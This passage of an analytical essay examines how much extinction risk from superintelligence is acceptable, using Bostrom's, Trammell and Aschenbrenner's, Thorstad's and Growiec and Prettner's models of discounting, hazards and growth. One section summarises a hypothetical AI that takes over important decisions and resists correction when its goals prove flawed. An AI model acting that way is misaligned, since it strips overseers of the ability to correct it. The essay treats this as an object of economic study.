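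Bostrom begins his 2026 paper with a go/no-go model of this kind, in which society launches superintelligence at once or never does. Without it, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. That corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

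(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom calls these assumptions conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

More generally, he writes m0 and m1 for yearly mortality before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 for the quality of life. The limit on risk is then 1 − q0m1/(q1m0). This is the break-even formula with a person's yearly chance of dying in place of civilisation's hazard and q1/q0 as the gain ratio. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it also doubled the quality of life, the limit would be 67 per cent.

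Discounting changes the 97 per cent considerably. With a pure time preference and no change in the quality of life, the formula becomes

p* = (ρ + 1/1400) / (ρ + 1/40).

The table gives illustrative results for zero and for the two rates that Bostrom calls low and medium.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Discounted years without superintelligence | Discounted years after success | p* | p* if life is also twice as good |
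|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40 years, and the acceptable risk falls to 44 per cent. The discount rate matters more here than it did for civilisation-level hazards of 0.1 or 0.2 per cent, where changing it from 1.5 to 5 per cent barely changed p*. This is because present mortality of 2.5 per cent a year is similar in size to the discount rates in dispute, so the technology removes a large part of the effective rate by reducing mortality.

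The formula also assumes that people face the same chance of dying every year, although most deaths come late in life. For someone certain to live exactly 40 more years without the technology, p* would be 0.47 at a time preference of 1.5 per cent and 0.72 at 3 per cent. This case probably describes a typical 30-year-old better than a constant risk of death does.

Older people would also accept more risk than younger people. With constant mortality and a time preference of 3 per cent, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 80 per cent, but someone with 70 years left only 31 per cent. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and more to gain. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to act sooner.

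Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about seventy and that further years add little. If so, most of the gain from living to 1,400 disappears and only the better quality of life remains. He thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to remove. Even now, many old people want to live longer. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

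The total view can give a very different answer about the same medicine. Suppose limited resources hold the population at 10 billion, so that fewer children are born as people live longer. Longer lives then add nothing to the total, because the same number of people are alive each year. If the medicine has no other benefit, p* is 1 and no risk is acceptable, whereas p* is 0.03 under the person-affecting view without discounting. If as many children were born each year as before, the population would eventually grow about nineteenfold. Under a total view without discounting, p* would then be about 0.05, provided civilisation lasted long enough for the growth to happen.

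### The dispute over the 97 per cent

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects most to the go/no-go model's restriction to people alive today, which he finds out of character for Bostrom. He recalls that in 2013 Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. That figure implies at least 10^16 future lives, about a million times the number of people alive now, and the model leaves them all out.

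Häggström adds that the model measures people's well-being but mostly leaves out what they want. Many people, himself included, care about what happens to humanity after they die. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He cites no survey to support this, but Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. A planner who simply adds up life-years is indifferent to that bet.

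Bostrom's later models therefore let extra years count for less, with a curvature of 0.26. On its own, that curvature would lower the acceptable risk without discounting only from 97 to 93 per cent. A more cautious person might demand a 90 per cent chance of survival before gambling for a doubled lifespan. With the same attitude at every length of life, this person would accept up to a 42 per cent risk for 1,400 years. Caution about ordinary lifespans can more than halve the limit, but the result is still far above Häggström's 1 per cent.

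Häggström also objects on grounds of consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This requirement would stand whatever the value of p*, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would lengthen the patient's life expectancy.

Commenters on LessWrong raised a further objection based on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. One commenter argued that almost everyone would find the second deal horrible, but that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, since the survivors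 could have descendants. By this argument, the first deal is acceptable under the model even though it is worse than one people would reject with disgust.

Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. It leaves out how gains and losses are distributed and the declining value of extra years. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected outcomes are identical. The lottery would also produce extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived. He thinks the person-affecting view is worth working out as one part of a more complex ethics, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth.

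This is a good defence of the arithmetic, and Bostrom does state that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The paper's wording gives him some support, since Bostrom heads the table of limits "Acceptable AI-risk" and writes in the abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

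The lottery comparison is also stronger than the reply suggests. Differences between killing and allowing deaths, or between equal and unequal outcomes, may explain why the lottery seems so terrible, but they do not show that losing all future generations is unimportant, which is the part of the objection that is relevant to p*.

To illustrate how concern for the future would change the result, suppose people value humanity's survival after their own deaths as much as k more years of their own lives, whether or not society launches superintelligence. Without discounting, p* becomes (40 + k)/(1400 + k). If k is 40, so that humanity's survival matters as much to them as the rest of their lives, the acceptable risk falls only from 97 to 94 per cent. For it to fall to about half, k would have to be 1,400.

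At a time preference of 3 per cent, the same degree of concern has a larger effect. If humanity's survival matters as much as the 18 discounted years people have left, the acceptable risk falls from 44 to 28 per cent.

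## Risks that remain after the choice

A society still faces risks to its survival after it refuses a technology or survives its introduction. The break-even formula represents these risks as a constant hazard on each path, h0 and h1, but real hazards change as technology advances. One path may be more dangerous than the other at first and much safer later. The discount rate then determines how much the early danger counts against the later safety.

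A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as the world stays in the same state. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that, unless somebody learns to deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which the entry also calls a step risk, comes from moving to a new state. In slides on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of working in a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. One technology can carry both kinds of risk. The first atomic test brought a brief worry about igniting the atmosphere, and the weapons that followed brought a chance of nuclear war in every later year.

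### A dangerous century

Suppose a society with a constant population can stand still or advance. Standing still carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year for ever, while advancing carries a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year for a century and none after that. To isolate the effect of the hazards, let yearly welfare be 1 on both paths. These figures are illustrative.

Standing still is worth 1/(ρ + 0.001). Advancing is worth

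(1 − e^(−100(ρ + 0.005)))/(ρ + 0.005) + e^(−100(ρ + 0.005))/ρ.

The first term is the value of the dangerous century, and the second is that of the safe years after it. The table gives both totals in years of present welfare. The last column applies if advancing also requires taking a one-time risk of extinction at the start.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Standing still | Advancing | p* for the gamble |
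|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 667 | 1,231 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 624 | 0.80 |
| 0.175% | 364 | 364 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 167 | 137 | none |
| 1% | 91 | 74 | none |
| 3% | 32 | 29 | none |

Advancing is better than standing still if the discount rate is below about 0.175 per cent, and worse if it is above that. A society that advances has a 61 per cent chance of surviving the century, compared with 90 per cent if it stands still. But a society that advances and survives the century is permanently safe, while one that stands still will eventually suffer a catastrophe, after 1,000 years on average.

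At discount rates above 0.175 per cent, advancing is worthwhile only if it raises yearly welfare, even without the initial gamble. The gain needed is 22 per cent at a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, 23 per cent at 1 per cent and 12 per cent at 3 per cent. Moderately patient people therefore have the most reason to refuse, because they care about most of the dangerous century but little about the safety beyond it. Very impatient people care little about either. Under the sign rule, which assumes constant hazards, a lower discount rate always moves p* in the same direction for a given technology. Here the direction changes because advancing first raises the hazard and then lowers it.

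If the society passes through the same stages in 50 years instead of 100, with the yearly hazard still at 0.5 per cent, its chance of survival rises from 61 to 78 per cent. Advancing is then better at any discount rate below about 0.4 per cent. This benefit depends on the danger being a state risk. If going twice as fast doubled the yearly hazard, survival would stay at 61 per cent, and if it quadrupled the hazard, survival would fall to 37 per cent.

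### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the argument about speed general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the first model of the December 2024 version, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, and technology keeps rising. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Because technology passes through each level once, they can add up the risk by level instead of by date:

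X = ∫ h(A) × (1/speed at A) dA,

where 1/speed is the time spent at each level. Faster progress shortens that time, so it lowers the risk incurred at every level it affects.

If X is finite, any lasting acceleration raises the chance of survival. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, so a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely, and a permanent one may make X finite. An acceleration can still raise the hazard in the short run by bringing dangerous technologies sooner, so people living through it may wrongly conclude that it reduces the chance of long-run survival.

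Stagnation makes catastrophe certain in this model, because any fixed hazard above zero adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to face the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. They leave natural catastrophes out of the model, citing an estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from these is below 1 in 870,000.

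In a discussion of an early version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that a thousand-year halt to growth should reduce the hazard to almost nothing, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. The reduction would depend on how much of the present danger comes from existing weapons and how much from ongoing research. Suppose a halt cut the hazard from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent a year. Catastrophe would still be certain eventually, after 10,000 years on average, but at a pure time preference of 0.5 per cent a year, the remaining hazard would reduce the future's discounted value by only about 2 per cent.

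The model therefore gives impatient people no reason to want faster growth for the sake of safety. Its conclusion is about the chance of surviving for ever, which matters most to someone with little or no pure time preference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

### Wealth and spending on safety

The first model assumes nothing about whether advanced technology will be safer. In the second, a planner can give up consumption to reduce the danger. A is now the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the share they actually consume. The rest pays for safety, such as systems for detecting pandemics, or represents what people lose by banning risky methods of production. With a constant b to set the scale, the hazard is

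h = b × A^α × x^β.

In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share as before, the hazard doubles too. If they instead hold consumption constant and spend the whole gain on safety, the share consumed, x, halves. This cuts the doubled hazard to a quarter, which is half its original level. Spending the gain on safety lowers the hazard below its original level only if β is larger than α.

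A poor society does best to spend nothing on safety, because extra consumption matters a lot to its people and the future that safety would protect is worth less. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. At some point safety becomes worth spending on, and the hazard, which had been rising, starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern some economists have found in pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the same change a "pivot to safety".

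The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if γ is above 1. In that case welfare has an upper limit, so the value of the future levels off while consumption becomes easier to give up, and the planner reduces the hazard by a steady percentage each year. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of the future keeps growing, but so slowly that the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t. Yearly risks that shrink at this rate add up without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero.

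The simulation assumes a discount rate of 2 per cent, a γ of 1.5, technology growing at 2 per cent a year and a present hazard of about 0.1 per cent. The hazard rises for roughly 25 years, peaks at just under 0.2 per cent and then declines slowly, eventually by 0.4 per cent a year. Civilisation's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. Less than a tenth of the cumulative risk comes before the peak, so even in this optimistic case the dangerous period lasts for centuries.

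A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, since humanity would skip ten years of danger. Someone who cared only about long-run survival should therefore accept a one-time transition risk of at most about 1.1 per cent for the leap.

Survival in this model requires sufficiently fast growth. With the simulation's values, the hazard eventually falls in inverse proportion to the fifth root of technology, so cumulative risk is finite only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Growth at a constant percentage rate is fast enough, but growth by a fixed amount each year is not. Wealth also affects policy much as patience does, in that permanently doubling the level of technology makes the planner about as careful as halving the discount rate would.

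### When development itself is dangerous

To add transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Without any safety policy, the effect of an acceleration depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. If ζ is exactly 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time spent exposed to it, so cumulative risk does not change. This is the case in Jones's models of risky research and AI, where stopping early avoids later experiments but performing the same experiments sooner does not change the risk. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together, so acceleration raises cumulative risk.

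A good policy response can reverse that last result. Once the planner starts paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Faster development increases the danger at each moment, so the planner pays for more protection. But in the simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety for about the first 25 years, and the threshold is 1 during that time.

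The higher threshold also depends on one safety measure protecting against several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are operating. Safety equipment doesn't have this advantage if every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the model as a limited study of transition risk, and there is little reason to trust the favourable threshold outside it.

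In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on the growth rate that minimises risk, which they say is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster development improves both consumption and the chance of survival. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), transition risk can limit the best speed, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

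The earlier dangerous century illustrates why. At s times normal speed it lasts 100/s years, so its annual state hazard of 0.5 per cent contributes 0.5/s to cumulative risk. Suppose that new experiments add 0.05 per cent a year at normal speed, and that this danger rises with the square of the speed. They then contribute 0.05 × s over the whole period. Cumulative risk is lowest at about 3.2 times normal speed, where the chance of survival is 73 per cent, compared with 58 per cent at normal speed. If the experiments instead add 2 per cent a year at normal speed, the best speed is half the normal one, which raises the chance of survival from 8 to 14 per cent.

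The best speed may therefore be positive but lower than the present one, in which case slowing down would be better. So 2PM, a business newsletter, goes too far when it concludes from the paper that only speed reduces exposure to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, and much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing in strict regulation sooner.

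### How a lasting hazard limits the stakes

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for treating survival as astronomically important depends on this hypothesis, and that the hypothesis is probably false.

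His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, with no discounting. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

Surviving one particular danger is worth no more than the future it preserves, and that future is likely to be short if the risk in each later century stays high. If that risk is 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

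Eliminating all of this century's risk, r, is worth exactly one century's value, v, however large r is. When r is 20 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, the effort is more likely to prevent a catastrophe but preserves a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, however, is worth v/(1000r), which is a hundred times higher when r is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent.

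Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but the gain is much smaller when risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 present centuries when r, the risk per century, is 0.2 per cent, but 4.5 when r is 20 per cent. If value is constant and r is 20 per cent, cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth just over half a present century.

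The limit holds unless risk falls sharply and stays low. The table gives Thorstad's results for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value, when the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
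| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 |

If the risk never fell, the same effort would be worth 0.1 centuries. Its value would be almost the same if the dangerous period were long, because humanity would probably not survive it. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the chance of surviving twenty centuries is about 1 per cent.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be hugely valuable. Bostrom imagined a future lasting a billion years. The risk per century must stay below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. That is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many people concerned about existential risk expect this century. A reduction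 that looks tiny over the whole billion years would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

Thorstad finds a different error in an estimate of the benefits of a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risk by 1 per cent. The estimate left out every other danger and assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. Using the high-end figure for biological risk, the programme would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, Thorstad finds that it would cost $50.

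### Objections to the growth model

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he doubts it for several reasons. One concerns the 2020 version of the model, in which the hazard rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety industry. People who fear extinction mostly worry about AI and engineered diseases, and these risks depend on technological progress, not directly on how much people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their later model withstands this criticism. That model makes the hazard rise directly with technology, so the reply seems adequate.

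A second objection is that spending may not buy enough safety. No amount of spending can yet deflect a large asteroid, and some experts fear that developing the technology to do so would add to the danger, because it could also direct asteroids towards the Earth. The later model does not resolve this objection, because it assumes that β is larger than α, which means that safety spending can always outpace technology. Without that assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable. Aschenbrenner had already conceded in 2020 that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and the returns to safety research diminish quickly.

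The third objection is that real governments do not behave like the model's planner. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others, and elected politicians look only a few years ahead. Growiec and Prettner add that the curve may never turn down if countries fail to coordinate, or if AI systems have their values fixed before anyone understands the danger.

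Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy may be far from optimal. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², and do not respond to technology. Cumulative risk is then finite if technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, but infinite if it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, so the faster growth makes catastrophe certain. International agreements and trust between governments may well develop on a roughly fixed timetable.

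Suppose governments in the simulation responded more weakly, giving the loss of the future only a twentieth of the weight that the planner does, as a country with a twentieth of the world's people might. By a rough recalculation, the hazard would rise for about 135 years instead of 25 and peak at around 1.6 per cent a year, and the chance of survival would drop from 65 per cent to about 2 per cent. Faster growth would still improve that chance by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. The claim that acceleration helps therefore depends much less on a strong policy response than the claim that humanity will probably survive.

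This recalculation also casts doubt on one of Thorstad's own arguments. He calculates that greater international unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, because the largest countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people. He thinks this is far too small an increase to end the time of perils. In the simulation, however, a factor of twenty makes the difference between almost certain extinction and probable survival.

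Thorstad is more convincing about settling space. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate for all existential risk. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing other risks, which is a large omission for anyone applying his conclusion to AI.

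The assumption that the hazard will stay high also needs justification. If natural extinction happens less than once in 870,000 years, the natural risk is at most about 0.01 per cent a century. A present risk of 20 per cent a century would then mean that the risk had very recently increased more than a thousandfold. Such a large and rapid change gives little reason to expect the risk to stay constant for thousands of years, although it doesn't show that the next change will be a decrease.

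### What each view implies for the gamble

Under the break-even formula, a high hazard that is the same on both paths does not change p* when the gain is permanent. It does change p* when the gain is temporary, or when the technology determines whether the hazard ever falls.

Suppose a technology raises yearly welfare by a quarter for one century and has no effect on it after that. The present hazard is 0.2 per cent a year, and it may either stay there forever or fall to 0.001 per cent after a century. The table gives illustrative values for the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, assuming a constant population.

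| Pure time preference (ρ) | Hazard never falls | Hazard falls whatever the society chooses | Hazard falls only if the technology succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 0.03% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 9.5% | 24% |
| 3% | 19% | 19% | 20% |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the dispute over the time of perils is irrelevant to the decision. The society can accept a risk of 19 or 20 per cent in every case, because the hazard falls too late to make much difference.

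With no pure time preference, the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on whether and how the danger will end. If Thorstad is right that it will persist, a century of better lives can justify a 4 per cent risk, because the future at stake is only 500 years long on average. If the danger will pass anyway, the same gain justifies a risk of about 1 in 3,600. If only this technology can end the danger, almost any chance of success is worth taking, because refusing it leaves humanity with the short future.

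So a belief in the time of perils can favour either caution or risk-taking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument supports a patient society in taking risks to advance only if refusing them would keep it in the dangerous period for longer. If other progress would end that period just as soon, the prospect of a long and valuable future is instead a reason to refuse all but the smallest risks.

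## When the gain and the catastrophe arrive

The break-even formula, like Jones's simplest model, assumes that the gain and the danger arrive together, which isn't true of many technologies. A nuclear power station may supply electricity for decades before its waste leaks, whereas a dangerous experiment may threaten everyone on the day it is run and yield useful knowledge only much later. When later years are discounted, the order of the gain and the danger can matter as much as their size.

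Suppose the gain begins in year L and the one-time danger occurs in year D. Yearly welfare is 1 without the technology and G once the gain begins, and the effective discount rate r stays constant.

If the gain comes first, adopting adds G − 1 units a year from year L onwards, which is worth (G − 1)e^(−rL)/r today. A catastrophe in year D would destroy G units a year from then on, worth Ge^(−rD)/r. The two balance when

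(G − 1)e^(−rL) = (1 − p*)Ge^(−rD), so

acceptable risk = 1 − p* = (1 − 1/G) × e^(r(D − L)).

If the danger comes first, a catastrophe destroys only the ordinary welfare of 1 unit a year, because the improvement has not started. The society receives the improvement only if it survives, so the two sides balance when

p*(G − 1)e^(−rL) = (1 − p*)e^(−rD), so

p* = 1 / (1 + (G − 1) × e^(−r(L − D))).

When L equals D, both formulas give the usual 1/G. Otherwise, the dates matter only through the gap between them, because postponing both by a century shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. The table gives illustrative acceptable risks for a gain ratio of 1.25.

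| Effective discount rate (r) | Gain 50 years before the danger | Both at once | Danger 50 years before the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 20% | 16% |
| 1% | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| 3% | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | even certain catastrophe | 20% | 2% |

At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, it hardly matters whether the gain or the danger comes first, because fifty years are a small part of the future that a patient society cares about. At 3 per cent, the acceptable risk is 17 times as high if the gain comes first. A delay can also outweigh a large difference in the size of the gain. At 3 per cent, a technology that doubles yearly welfare fifty years after the danger justifies a risk of 18 per cent, slightly less than the risk justified by a technology that raises welfare by a quarter at once.

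If a technology raises welfare by a quarter immediately but causes certain extinction fifty years later, a society should accept it at discount rates above about 3.2 per cent. The extra welfare makes up a fifth of the improved future's discounted value, and at those rates the years lost to extinction make up less than a fifth.

When the date of the catastrophe is uncertain, using the average date gives the wrong acceptable risk. Suppose the gain starts now and the catastrophe is equally likely to come now or in a century. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the acceptable risk is 38 per cent, whereas assuming the catastrophe comes in year 50 would give 90 per cent. The acceptable risk is lower because an immediate catastrophe would do much more discounted damage than one in a century, so it accounts for most of the expected loss.

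### Does this count against discounting welfare?

The planner would accept certain extinction in year 50, giving up everyone then alive and all later generations, in exchange for fifty years in which life was a quarter better. This looks like a strong objection to discounting.

Parfit described a milder case in *The Further Future*. A community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards somewhat for two centuries, then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands of people. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a thousand deaths two centuries from now count for no more than two or three today. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit asked how much weight such remote effects deserve, including accidental deaths from escaped radiation. He thought their remoteness in time was no reason to care less about them.

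Discounting does not always favour recklessness, as the danger-first column shows. Parfit's *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) concerns the more usual case of public projects that cost money now and bring benefits over a long period. Discounting those benefits gives the present generation an excuse not to make sacrifices for later ones. When a technology brings gains early and harm later, discounting gives the present generation an excuse to take the gains and leave the harm to later generations.

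Someone who favours discounting could reply that 3 per cent is too high for welfare, because most official rates also allow for rising incomes. If welfare is discounted only at the British government's 0.5 per cent rate for pure time preference, the acceptable risk with a fifty-year gap falls to 26 per cent. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a lower rate only postpones the date at which certain extinction becomes acceptable, from 54 years after the gain at 3 per cent to 161 years at 1 per cent and 322 years at 0.5 per cent. It is hard to see why people living 322 years from now should be more expendable than those living 54 years from now.

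The objection has much less force when the discount rate reflects real danger, because danger, as Growiec and Prettner observe, gives people a reason to consume early. Suppose ρ is zero but civilisation faces a background hazard of 3.3 per cent a year. It then has only a 19 per cent chance of reaching year 50, so it would usually have ended before a catastrophe due that year. Accepting that catastrophe in exchange for fifty better years would be sensible. The arithmetic is identical with a pure time preference of 3.3 per cent and no background hazard, even though civilisation is then certain to survive until the catastrophe.

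So the result counts against pure time preference, more strongly at higher rates, but not against discounting for the chance that civilisation will already have ended.

A person-affecting view leads to a similar conclusion without any time preference. If everyone now alive has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, that rate replaces r. A permanent 25 per cent improvement in their lives then justifies a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe fifty years later, or certain catastrophe after 64 years. In Parfit's example, the choice of energy policy affects who is born, so most of the victims would never have existed under the safer policy. Parfit nevertheless held that harm to people who don't exist yet is an objection to a choice. For example, someone who leaves a man-trap on their land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

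### A danger that never ends

The one-time danger above ends in year D, but a technology may instead add to the hazard for as long as civilisation lasts. Suppose it raises welfare from 1 to G at once and adds Δ to the yearly hazard for ever. Adopting is worth G/(r + Δ) and refusing is worth 1/r, so the largest acceptable addition is

Δ = (G − 1) × r.

As the effective discount rate falls to zero, the acceptable addition to the annual hazard also falls to zero, while the acceptable one-time risk stays at 20 per cent. A planner with an effective rate of 0.1 per cent gives weight to about a thousand years of welfare, so even a small added risk each year removes a large part of the total.

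A temporary hazard lies between the two. The illustrative figures below assume a gain ratio of 1.25 that starts at once.

| Effective discount rate (r) | One-time risk now | Extra yearly hazard for 50 years | Extra yearly hazard for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.46% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.58% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 20% | 0.91% | 0.75% |
| 5% | 20% | 1.32% | 1.25% |

Whether the extra hazard lasts fifty years or for ever makes little difference to an impatient planner. But at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, the acceptable hazard is 18 times as high if it will end after fifty years as if it will never end. A patient society therefore needs evidence, rather than just a promise, that a dangerous period will end.

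The limit stays above zero if the society already faces some danger. With no pure time preference, a constant population and a background hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, r is 0.2 per cent and the society could accept an extra hazard of 0.05 per cent a year. Its expected future would shorten from 500 years to 400, but it would enjoy each year a quarter more.

### Delayed extinction in Growiec and Prettner's model

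In *The Economics of p(doom)*, unlike in Jones, the danger from AI can come after the gain. Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI that takes over important decisions with good goals but resists correction when those goals later turn out to be flawed. Its rapid growth might slowly poison the environment, make a war or an engineered disease more likely, or leave people without purpose. The AI might also stop working after people could no longer live without it.

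Their planner again compares AI-driven growth with safe growth of 1.75 per cent a year. With AI-driven growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 42 years after the takeover under logarithmic utility, 196 years at γ = 1.5 and 379 years at γ = 2. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, the minimum waits rise to 267, 3,567 and 6,551 years.

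The gain-first formula explains the wait of 196 years. At γ = 1.5, the planner accepts an immediate risk of 0.28 per cent, and 196 years of discounting at 3 per cent reduce the weight of everything after that to the same 0.28 per cent. The formula also gives roughly the 1.2 per cent acceptable risk that Growiec and Prettner report for a danger that falls fifty years after the takeover. Discounting over those fifty years multiplies the acceptable immediate risk by e^(0.03 × 50), or about 4.5.

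The length of the wait, like their immediate risks, depends on how far above zero they set the welfare of present life. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones estimates, the wait falls from 196 years to about 63 in an illustrative recalculation.

### Their mounting hazard

Growiec and Prettner also study a hazard that rises with consumption. In the version with an upper limit, the yearly hazard in year t is

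m(t) = m̄ × (1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1))),

where C(t) is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and ζ, which they set at 0.00005, controls how quickly the hazard rises. The quantity they solve for, m̄, is the ceiling that the hazard approaches as consumption grows without limit. It is neither today's hazard nor the total chance of extinction. The table gives the highest ceiling the planner would accept with AI-driven growth of 30 per cent.

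| Discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.41% a year | 1.6 in a million | 4 in a billion |
| 1% | 1.06% a year | 22 in a million | 72 in a billion |
| 3% | 1.65% a year | 88 in a million | 360 in a billion |
| 5% | 1.96% a year | 149 in a million | 681 in a billion |

A lower discount rate reduces the acceptable annual hazard in every column. Cutting the rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent divides the acceptable hazard by about 5 under logarithmic utility, by 93 at γ = 1.5 and by 166 at γ = 2. Under logarithmic utility, the same cut raises the acceptable one-time risk from 34 to 88 per cent. A patient planner values the enormous incomes of the distant future and will accept a large one-time risk to reach them, but a lasting hazard makes it unlikely that anyone will survive to receive them. With a hazard of 1.96 per cent a year, civilisation has only a 14 per cent chance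 of surviving a century.

This risk behaves almost like a constant hazard, although Growiec and Prettner call it "mounting". Their other results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence. At that level, the formula gives a starting hazard of about 90 per cent of its ceiling, and growth of 30 per cent a year soon raises it the rest of the way. Multiplying the discount rate by the acceptable one-time risk reproduces all the figures for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 to within about 7 per cent. The table is therefore of little use for assessing dangers that build up slowly over generations, for which discounting would matter more.

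The very low numbers at higher γ are again largely due to where zero is set on the welfare scale. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and the hazard is constant, the acceptable hazard at γ = 1.5 becomes about 0.009, 0.13, 0.54 and 0.90 per cent a year at the four discount rates. These values are about 60 times the published ones, but patience still has a large effect, with the highest value about a hundred times the lowest.

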